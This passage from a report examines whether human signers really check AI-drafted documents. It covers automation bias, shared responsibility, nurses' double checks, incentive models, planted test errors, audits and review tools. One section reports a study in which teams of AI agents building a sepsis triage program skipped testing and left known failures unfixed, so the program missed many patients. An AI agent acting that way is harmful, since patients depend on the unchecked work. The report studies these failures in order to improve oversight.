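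The audit studies are the best evidence from real work, and they suggest that a personal signature has little or no effect. The British results are encouraging, but a large benefit should also have appeared in the Netherlands and did not, and the better-controlled American study found little. These studies all concern adding one person's name where a firm was already liable and inspectors were already checking, which is roughly a hospital doctor's situation. A signature might have a larger effect where nobody had been accountable before.

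The evidence from executives is mostly inconclusive, though the Indian study is suggestive. No evidence still supports signing at the top of a form. The court cases are strong evidence that people will sign AI text they haven't properly checked, even when they risk losing money and damaging their reputations, but the cases can't show how many more people would do so without Rule 11.

On current evidence, a hospital or regulator that adds a signature line and changes nothing else should expect at most a modest gain in accuracy. The experiments give somewhat more reason to expect a gain if signers know that someone will regularly ask them how they checked.

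## Do people check less when a machine or a colleague also checks?

Skitka's students each monitored the automation alone, but an AI-drafted document usually passes through several people, and each may leave the checking to someone else. Suppose a manager at the pepper company gets a chatbot to draft the food safety plan, an outside consultant reviews it and the owner signs it. The manager doesn't question the pH test because the consultant knows the science. The consultant skims that page, assuming the manager has compared it with what workers do on the line. The owner signs because two people have already been through the plan. Each makes a reasonable guess about the others, but nobody catches the instruction to test the brine too early.

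Diffusion of responsibility, where people check less carefully because someone else is also checking, can happen without automation bias. If two nurses work out a child's dose by hand, each may be less careful because the other is doing it too. A doctor who runs a rural practice alone may have automation bias without diffusion of responsibility. The doctor knows nobody else will read the AI scribe's note and feels fully responsible for it, but accepts a wrong dose because the scribe has been right for months. Showing the doctor some of the scribe's past mistakes might help. It wouldn't help the nurses, who would probably check more carefully if each thought nobody else was checking.

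### What a second reviewer should add

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and a careful reviewer catches 70 of them. An equally good, independent second reviewer should catch 70 percent of the remaining 30, which leaves 9. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does the same calculation but warns that people who share a task are rarely completely independent. If each reviewer catches only half the errors because there is another reviewer, 25 get through, almost as many as the 30 that one careful reviewer would miss.

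| First reviewer catches | Second reviewer catches | Errors that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | No second reviewer | 30 |
| 70% | 70% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 45% | 45% | 30 |

Two reviewers can each become much less careful before they do worse together than one careful person, but at that point the organisation is paying two people for one person's result.

Reviewers' knowledge matters as well as their effort. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors involve chemistry that neither reviewer knows, and both reviewers find all the others. Each catches 70 percent, but together they still miss the same 30.

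### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a joint or "primed" check, the first nurse shares the answer, for example by holding up the syringe and asking whether 5 millilitres looks right.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nurses did more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent were independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, did not significantly reduce errors compared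 with a single nurse checking. IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors* reports that each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked even though they weren't required to, according to pslhub's summary of the study (2020). This may be because a nurse who chooses to ask a colleague wants a real answer, or because the nurses who ask are more careful anyway. The study included too few independent checks to show how well those work.

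A signature rule can encourage primed checks, the weaker kind. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports observations of children's wards where two registered nurses had to "sign for" each medicine. The nurses met this requirement with primed checks, which the paper calls "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight planted errors and hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double check.

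Some evidence supports double checks. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked them to a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses. A survey of 89 Italian newborn units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, is harder to interpret. Units where a second nurse checked preparation only for high-risk drugs were much more likely to report frequent errors than units that checked every drug, but units with no second check didn't differ significantly from those that checked every drug. The units counted their own errors, so more careful units may have reported more. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies, one of which linked double checks to fewer errors.

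The hospital studies also can't show that nurses check less *because* a colleague is checking. Zhao's team found that nurses skip or rush double checks for many other reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available.

### Inspectors who know someone else is looking

In a laboratory experiment that Cymek reviews, people checked a document for errors, either alone or after someone else had checked it. Those who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time on the document and missed more errors than people working alone, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

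In Cymek's experiments, people searched simulated breast scans for a letter E hidden in the noise. In the first experiment, people worked in pairs, and the second inspector couldn't see what their partner had marked. Neither put in less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71 percent of the letters, compared with 40 percent for one person. That was slightly more than the 64 percent or so expected from two independent inspectors.

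In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that the researchers had placed but presented as their partner's. The marks were always right until the last quarter of the task, when they disappeared. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from second inspectors, so the gap between first and second inspectors may be mostly due to first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their marks. In the last quarter, pairs found about 67 percent of the letters, and people working alone found about 36 percent.

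These results are encouraging for double-checking, but the participants did only one simple task for about an hour. In an earlier experiment, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. The second person checked substantially less after seeing a reliable partner's results, although the pairs still caught more defects than individuals. In another experiment, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant at the same time together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone. A doctor with many patients waiting and many AI drafts to review is probably closer to the situations in these two experiments than to the search for the letter E.

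### The robot that had already inspected the boards

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the colleague with a robot arm called Panda. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Half worked alone. The others believed that Panda had already inspected each board, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the task, but then Panda missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working with Panda.

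The students with Panda uncovered almost all of each image and spent as long on it as the others. They also reported feeling just as responsible for the task and trying just as hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students looked at the defects without really taking them in. If so, a hospital couldn't detect the problem by asking doctors whether they feel responsible for their notes or by timing how long each note stays open. By contrast, in an earlier experiment where people filled gift bags with cotton balls, those working with a robot performed as well as those working alone but tended to report making less effort.

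The circuit-board result may not show diffusion of responsibility. The students' sense of responsibility didn't fall, and they had good reason to trust the robot after it made 72 correct marks in a row, so automation bias explains the result at least as well. They had also watched a physical robot at work, and might not treat a chatbot as a colleague in the same way.

The students with Panda also let far fewer defects through overall. People working alone missed about a fifth of the 96 defects, or roughly 19. Panda marked 91 correctly and its partners found 3.3 of the other five, so fewer than two got through, assuming that nobody deleted a correct mark. If those students had been as attentive as the ones working alone, fewer than one would have got through. Their lower attention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, from a very low level.

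### When the colleagues are AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which requirement mattered more.

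In the teams, a manager agent split the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the last two.

The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they knew. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. These behaviours seem to explain most of the gap in this task. They explained much less of a smaller gap in a second task, building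 a program that recommends news articles.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't solve the problem either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though the benefit varied by model. Having both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the manager raised it by about 32 points and was the most reliable fix.

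Some of this may not apply to people. AI agents don't get bored, worry about blame or resent extra work, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible obedience to instructions. All the agents were versions of Claude. But even conscientious people may not check the whole product if no one has that job. The pepper company's engineer and officer could both do their own jobs carefully without comparing their flow figures.

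### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

In April 2026 the South African government published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page draft were to sources that didn't exist. An organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, and the news outlet News24 reported the false references. Malatsi withdrew the policy on April 26, 16 days after publication.

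Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the draft AI policy had already been through several stages of writing, review and approval. Cabinet had approved it for comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), and iAfrica reports that President Cyril Ramaphosa had approved it too. Two officials later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The department's director-general also attributed the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated and used as background, but she didn't confirm that the false ones had come from it.

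Malatsi said his side had given the department robust feedback from the first draft (Schutters, 2026), but he also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026). One person could have looked up all 67 references in a day at five minutes each. A reader can argue hard about what a policy should say and still assume that whoever wrote the footnotes has checked them.

The case shows that a document can pass through many senior people without anyone doing a simple check. It doesn't prove that they checked less because they expected others to check, since it isn't clear what each reader assumed. The officials who used ChatGPT may simply have trusted it, and ministers may never have thought that references needed checking. In a similar case, the Department of Home Affairs suspended two officials after News24 found more than 100 invented references in its white paper on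 citizenship and immigration.

### Would one named signer fix it?

Some evidence supports making one named person responsible for checking, so that this person can't assume somebody else has done it. In the research Cymek reviews, people slack off less in groups when others can see and judge their individual work. Among the AI agents, naming one safety lead also worked better than telling every agent it was responsible.

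However, the safety lead was told to make sure the whole program was safe, and it could change any part. A person who signs at the end of a chain may not have the time or power to do that much, in which case naming them mostly creates a moral crumple zone. The signer also has the best excuse for assuming that others have checked, since several people have usually handled the document by then.

Naming a signer can make the other reviewers less careful. Suppose two reviewers each catch half the errors, so 25 out of 100 get through. The company then names one of them as the signer, who becomes more careful and catches 70 percent. If the other reviewer relaxes and catches only 30 percent, 21 errors get through, which is a small improvement. If the other reviewer catches only 10 percent, 27 get through, which is more than before.

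South Africa already had a minister, Malatsi, who was publicly answerable for the policy. He withdrew it in his own name and had to explain himself to Parliament, where he accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". The department suspended the two officials and appointed seven outside experts to review the next draft, a job that explicitly includes checking the references. The redraft isn't due before March 2027, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026).

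## What would make a signer check properly?

Naming one person as responsible for a document helps only if that person has a reason to check it. Suppose a doctor receives an AI-drafted note that would take $5 worth of their time to review. Assume for now that the doctor cares only about their own time and money.

### When checking pays

A doctor who signs without reading saves $5 but may face a penalty if the note is wrong and somebody traces the error back to them. Reading the note doesn't remove that risk completely, because the doctor will miss some errors. It removes only the part that comes from errors the doctor would have caught. A self-interested signer therefore reviews the note if:

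cost of review < error rate × chance of catching the error × chance that someone traces a missed error × penalty

Suppose 1 note in 100 is wrong, a doctor who reads the notes would catch 80 percent of the errors, and someone traces 10 percent of the errors that get through. Reading a note then lowers the chance of a penalty by 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.0008, so the $5 review is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $6,250. At exactly $6,250, an unread note costs the doctor $6.25 in expected penalties, and a note they read costs the same, with $5 in time and $1.25 in expected penalties for missed errors.

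If the hospital buys a better AI that is wrong only once in 10,000 notes, the penalty must exceed $625,000 to make the same doctor check, because each review is now a hundred times less likely to prevent anything.

An 80 percent detection rate is also generous, since the doctors who edited AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a third of the errors. At that rate, the penalty would have to be about $15,000 even with the worse AI.

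### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, studied the same problem from the employer's side in 2025 and called it the "human-AI contracting paradox". In their model, a firm hires a worker who has an AI tool and can also put in their own effort, which the worker would rather avoid. The firm pays according to output and usually can't see the effort. A worker who submits the AI's answer unchanged will nearly always be right.

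Suppose a hospital checks every note and pays the doctor a bonus for each correct one. If the AI gets 1 note in 100 wrong, the doctor's review changes the outcome in 0.8 percent of notes, so the bonus has to be $625 per correct note to make a $5 review worthwhile. If the AI gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, the bonus has to be $62,500. Nearly all of that money would go to the doctor for notes that the AI got right by itself.

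*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If a firm pays a fixed bonus per correct output, the expected payment needed to sustain effort rises at least in inverse proportion to the error rate. Random spot checks don't help, because a hospital that checks a tenth of the notes must pay ten times as much for each correct one it checks. More complicated schemes, such as a large bonus for a near-perfect record or for agreeing with a second reviewer, might slow the increase but can't stop it.

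The proof assumes that workers are rational, know how often the AI is wrong, are paid only for accuracy, and can't be paid less than zero. The last assumption matters for signers, because courts and licensing boards can impose penalties on them. Threatening a penalty costs the hospital much less than paying a $62,500 bonus, but a doctor with $300,000 in savings can't pay a $625,000 fine.

According to Wharton's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, a firm facing these costs might sensibly delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable tool that keeps people alert. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier, related argument by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, who found that a better AI can be bad for a firm if people respond by putting in less effort.

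*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that this can happen even if the AI fails just as often as before. If the AI does more of the work when it succeeds, people put in less effort, so they have less of their own work to fall back on when it fails. The paper also warns that people may lose skill if they rely on AI passively. A doctor who is out of practice may catch fewer errors, which would raise the necessary penalty again.

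An AI is easier to supervise if its mistakes are predictable. Suppose the scribe makes one mistake in 10,000 notes, always in the list of drugs, and checking the list costs only 50 cents of the doctor's time. The penalty needed to make the doctor check then falls from $625,000 to $62,500.

### Recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

The best-known experiment on this problem used older prediction software. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their choices against the candidates' scores in an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always, and knew how accurate theirs was.

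Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 percent AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85 percent AI spent slightly less time than recruiters without AI. This fits the theory that people try less when the AI is better, although the number of times recruiters clicked to see more information didn't differ significantly.

The results for accuracy are much weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI made the right decision about 75 percent of the time, and those with the better AI about 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse AI also scored higher on a second measure, which gave more credit for being confident when right, but that result was only borderline significant.

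Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson. The better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if the recruiters had accepted all its answers, so their interventions made the results worse. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the difference in accuracy, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear. The results from recruiters with the almost perfect AI also support Collins's reading. These recruiters knew it was right more than 99 percent of the time and still overruled it often enough to lower their own accuracy to about 85 percent.

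A doctor signing a scribe's note is in a better position than these recruiters because the doctor heard what the patient said. The recruiters had to guess mathematical ability from limited information in a job application. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people spend less time checking a better AI, but it does little to show that a hospital should buy a worse one.

### Insurance, pride and fear

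The penalty in the formula is only what the signer personally loses. If a malpractice insurer pays a $1 million award and the doctor loses $10,000 in time, stress and higher premiums, the penalty is $10,000. That is enough to justify checking the 1-in-100 AI but far too little to justify checking the 1-in-10,000 AI. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging careless signers more or demanding audits. Insurance can't give a suspended doctor their licence back, so a small risk of serious discipline may matter more to a doctor than a larger risk of a lawsuit.

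Most doctors also care whether their patients get hurt. Suppose a doctor would pay $500 of their own money to prevent an error, whether or not anyone would trace it. That lowers the necessary penalty from $6,250 to $1,250 with the 1-in-100 AI, but only from $625,000 to $620,000 with the 1-in-10,000 AI, because the doctor so rarely has an error to prevent.

Pride in doing the job properly can make a signer check however rarely the AI is wrong. A doctor who would be ashamed to sign any unread note will read them all. The contracting models leave this motive out if they count only effort and pay, and it may explain why many people check things without a financial reason to do so. But this pride is hard to maintain when people see their colleagues click "approve" without checking and go home earlier.

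Signers may also care how they compare with the AI. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the person deciding would rather the AI turned out to be wrong. The AI's error shows that they are better than the machine if they were right, and lets them share the blame if they were wrong too. In the model, a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions because people rely on it less.

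A very large penalty may change what signers do without making them more accurate. Signers usually face a penalty for an error they let through, but rarely for an unnecessary correction or test, so a radiologist who fears the penalty might follow up every finding the AI flagged. Some doctors might refuse to use the AI even where it would help patients.

Heavy penalties also give people a reason to hide mistakes. A doctor who notices an error the day after signing a note can correct it openly or hope nobody finds it. If more doctors stay quiet, investigators trace fewer errors, and the penalty has to rise to have the same effect.

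Liability loses much of its purpose if it doesn't lead to checking, though it may still determine who pays. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh compare liability for AI developers with liability for operators of AI systems. In their model, operator liability can be desirable only if it makes operators monitor the system.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose putting deliberate errors into a small share of the AI's outputs and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct them. Reviewers know that some outputs contain planted errors, but not which ones. Their incentive to check then depends on how often the organisation plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them.

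Suppose a hospital plants an error in 1 draft in 50 and always scores the result. Every missed test error is then traced, so the penalty needs to be only about $313 ($5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8)). The required penalty is the same whether the AI is wrong once in 100 notes or once in 10,000.

A bonus for catching test errors would probably be fairer than a penalty for missing them, since even a careful doctor would miss a fifth of them. If the hospital paid $313 for each test error caught, it would spend about $5 per note on average, which is what the review costs the doctor. The ordinary bonus for correct notes would cost the hospital at least $625 per note.

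Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulations with data from an election survey and a study of proteins. It cost roughly 70 to 80 percent less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. But the simulated workers behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Nobody seems to have tested whether paying doctors to find planted errors makes their signed notes more accurate.

Airport security software has long inserted images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to test screeners, and companies that pay people to label data often include questions with known answers. Tests for AI-assisted work have to include cases where the AI is wrong, because the AI would get most ordinary test questions right and a worker who copied its answers would pass.

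If a hospital planted a false drug dose in a note and a doctor signed it, the software would have to remove the dose before a colleague or pharmacist could read it. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. Doctors tested only on wrong doses might learn to check only doses and keep missing instructions that were left out.

Planted errors suit people who sign many similar documents. The owner of the pepper company may sign one food safety plan and not see another for years, so there are no 50 drafts to hide a test among. The company could still give its outside consultant a practice plan with the brine test in the wrong place and see whether the consultant notices.

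### Random audits

Auditors can examine whether a signed document is correct or whether the signer checked it. Hospitals might choose to look for errors, but this does little to make signers check when errors are rare. Even if auditors found every error that a doctor missed, the penalty needed to make the doctor check would be $625 with the AI that errs 1 time in 100 and $62,500 with the AI that errs 1 time in 10,000.

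Auditing whether the doctor reviewed the note avoids this problem. Suppose auditors pick 1 signed note in 100 and can reliably tell whether the doctor reviewed it by looking at which records the doctor opened and asking how the doctor confirmed the diagnosis. They would catch a doctor who hadn't reviewed a selected note even if the note was correct, so a $500 penalty would be enough with either AI.

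| Measure | Penalty needed if 1 output in 100 is wrong | Penalty needed if 1 in 10,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No extra measure | $6,250 | $625,000 |
| Better tools cut the cost of review to $1 | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| Auditors trace every error the signer misses | $625 | $62,500 |
| Auditors check whether the signer reviewed 1 output in 100 | $500 | $500 |
| Planted errors in 1 draft in 50 | $313 | $313 |

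(The last two rows leave out the small extra incentive that comes from real errors.)

The flight-simulation experiments give some support for asking people how they checked. Students monitored automation more carefully if they expected to justify their accuracy, but pilots didn't respond the same way. Software logs are also weaker evidence of careful checking than they look. In the circuit-board experiment, the log would have shown nothing wrong with the students who thought a robot had already inspected the boards. They uncovered almost all of each image but still missed more defects than students who didn't think so.

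### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another option is for signers to form their own view before seeing the AI's. A radiologist can easily do this by reading a scan first. If a doctor had to write a whole note first, the AI scribe would save no time. But the doctor could enter the diagnosis, any drug changes and the follow-up plan before the draft appears, and the software could highlight any differences. The pepper company's consultant could list the main hazards before opening the chatbot's plan.

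The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The inspectors in Cymek's first experiment kept up their effort when they couldn't see their partner's marks, but the partners were people, not AI.

An independent opinion also has to be combined with the AI's, which people often do badly. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often using the same information, which made agreement between them weaker evidence than it seemed.

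A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer could become more stubborn about it. So when the two disagree, the software should probably ask the doctor to give a reason for whichever answer they choose, and it should make both answers equally easy to accept.

### Limits on each reviewer's workload

The formula uses a fixed cost of review, but a heavy workload raises that cost. Reviewing the first note of the day may take $5 worth of a doctor's time, but by the fortieth, the doctor may have to miss dinner with their children to review it.

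More work also leaves less time for each item. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who must review every AI output because nobody can tell in advance which ones are wrong. If the worker spends *t* units of time on a wrong output, they correct it with probability 1 − e^(−t). A worker who spends one unit on each output corrects about 63 percent of the errors, and one who spends half a unit corrects about 39 percent.

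If a tenth of all drafts are wrong and a doctor spends one unit of time on each of 100 drafts, about 4 of the 10 errors reach the record. If the hospital doubles the number of drafts but gives the doctor no extra time, about 12 of the 20 errors reach it, more than triple the original number. The figures depend on a formula that nobody has fitted to doctors, but the direction seems right.

Some evidence comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research finding that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and more of those patents are of doubtful validity. This evidence is relevant to permitting because patent examination is quite similar to reviewing permit applications, and the examiners were doing their real jobs. It doesn't show how many AI-drafted notes a doctor can safely sign in a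 day. A hospital would have to find that out by measuring how many planted errors its doctors catch at different workloads.

A limit also needs some flexibility. Forty routine follow-up notes may take less time to check than ten notes on patients with several serious illnesses, so a simple count would encourage doctors to pick the easy ones. And if the hospital lowers the limit without hiring anyone or dropping any work, unsigned notes will pile up.

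### Tools that show the source

Better software can make review easier by showing the signer where each claim came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared ways to do this. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

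One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that ordinary search software picked as the best matches for the AI's answer. The last group saw an explanation written by a language model.

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted (about 70% were right) | Errors caught (calculated from the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
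| Three source passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

Both tools made review faster, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who read the explanations were significantly worse at catching errors. They accepted nearly every answer, which had little effect on their overall accuracy because most of the answers were right. A hospital that measured only speed and overall accuracy might well choose the explanations, even though its doctors' main job is to catch the errors.

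Participants didn't say they trusted the explanations more than the passages or the full article, but they did have more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. A doctor could therefore sincerely report being sceptical of an AI's explanations while becoming less sceptical of its notes.

The comparison was somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed the model to justify the answer. Even so, the model sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong. A model asked to argue both for and against each answer might have done less damage. The participants also weren't experts and had little reason to care about threatened animals.

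Source passages have limits too. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the difference could have been chance. Three short extracts can confirm that a patient mentioned chest pain, but they may leave out the patient saying ten minutes later that it was from lifting boxes. A good review tool for notes would show the relevant passage and let the doctor open the full transcript from there, which requires the hospital to keep the transcript.

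### More output than anyone can read

All these remedies depend on having enough reviewers, and Naito argues that some fields won't. The total work of review is the number of documents multiplied by the time each one needs. AI makes documents easier to produce, so this total can grow by a percentage every year, while an office usually adds roughly the same number of reviewers each year. At those rates, the work eventually exceeds what the reviewers can handle, however large the office's initial advantage.

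In Naito's model, if the work grows 30 percent a year, an office that doubles its reviewers and then stops hiring delays the problem by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the work by 95 percent delays it by 11.4 years. The model's growth rates are assumed, but there are signs of rapid growth in places. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

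The argument applies best where anyone can submit a document, as with permit applications. It applies much less to medical notes, because a hospital won't have ten times as many patients just because notes are easier to write. Food safety plans are probably in between, since a company has a limited number of products but could revise its plans far more often.

Naito proposes limiting the flow of documents by scoring features an office can count, such as pages and references, and making applicants who exceed a cap wait longer. In Naito's simulations, this delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. But it could be unfair, because a mine needs a longer permit application than the pepper company's pipe, and a page count doesn't separate necessary detail from padding.

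The more attractive reply is that people don't have to review everything. With the AI that makes one error in 10,000, a $5 review that catches 80 percent of errors is worthwhile for society only if the average error would do more than $62,500 of harm. A wrong dose of a blood thinner might easily do that much harm, but a wrong clinic phone number in a reminder letter almost certainly wouldn't. A hospital that stopped reviewing its reminder letters could spend the time on prescriptions.

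*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found some support for this in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Also showing those people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit.

However, an AI could be very confident but wrong in saying that workers should test the brine just after filling the jar, and that mistake could kill a customer. An organisation would therefore have to sort its documents by how much harm an error could do as well as by how likely one is. It would also have to keep checking a random sample of the documents that would otherwise go unreviewed, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals.

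Many sign-off rules don't allow this kind of sorting. Medicare requires a signature on a scribed note whether it records a sore throat or a heart attack. If a hospital decides that nobody needs to read the sore-throat notes, the doctor still has to sign them. The hospital's software could adopt the FDA's idea of stating what each signature means and offer "responsible for the care, note not reviewed" as an option. A colleague who opened the record later would then know to be careful with it.
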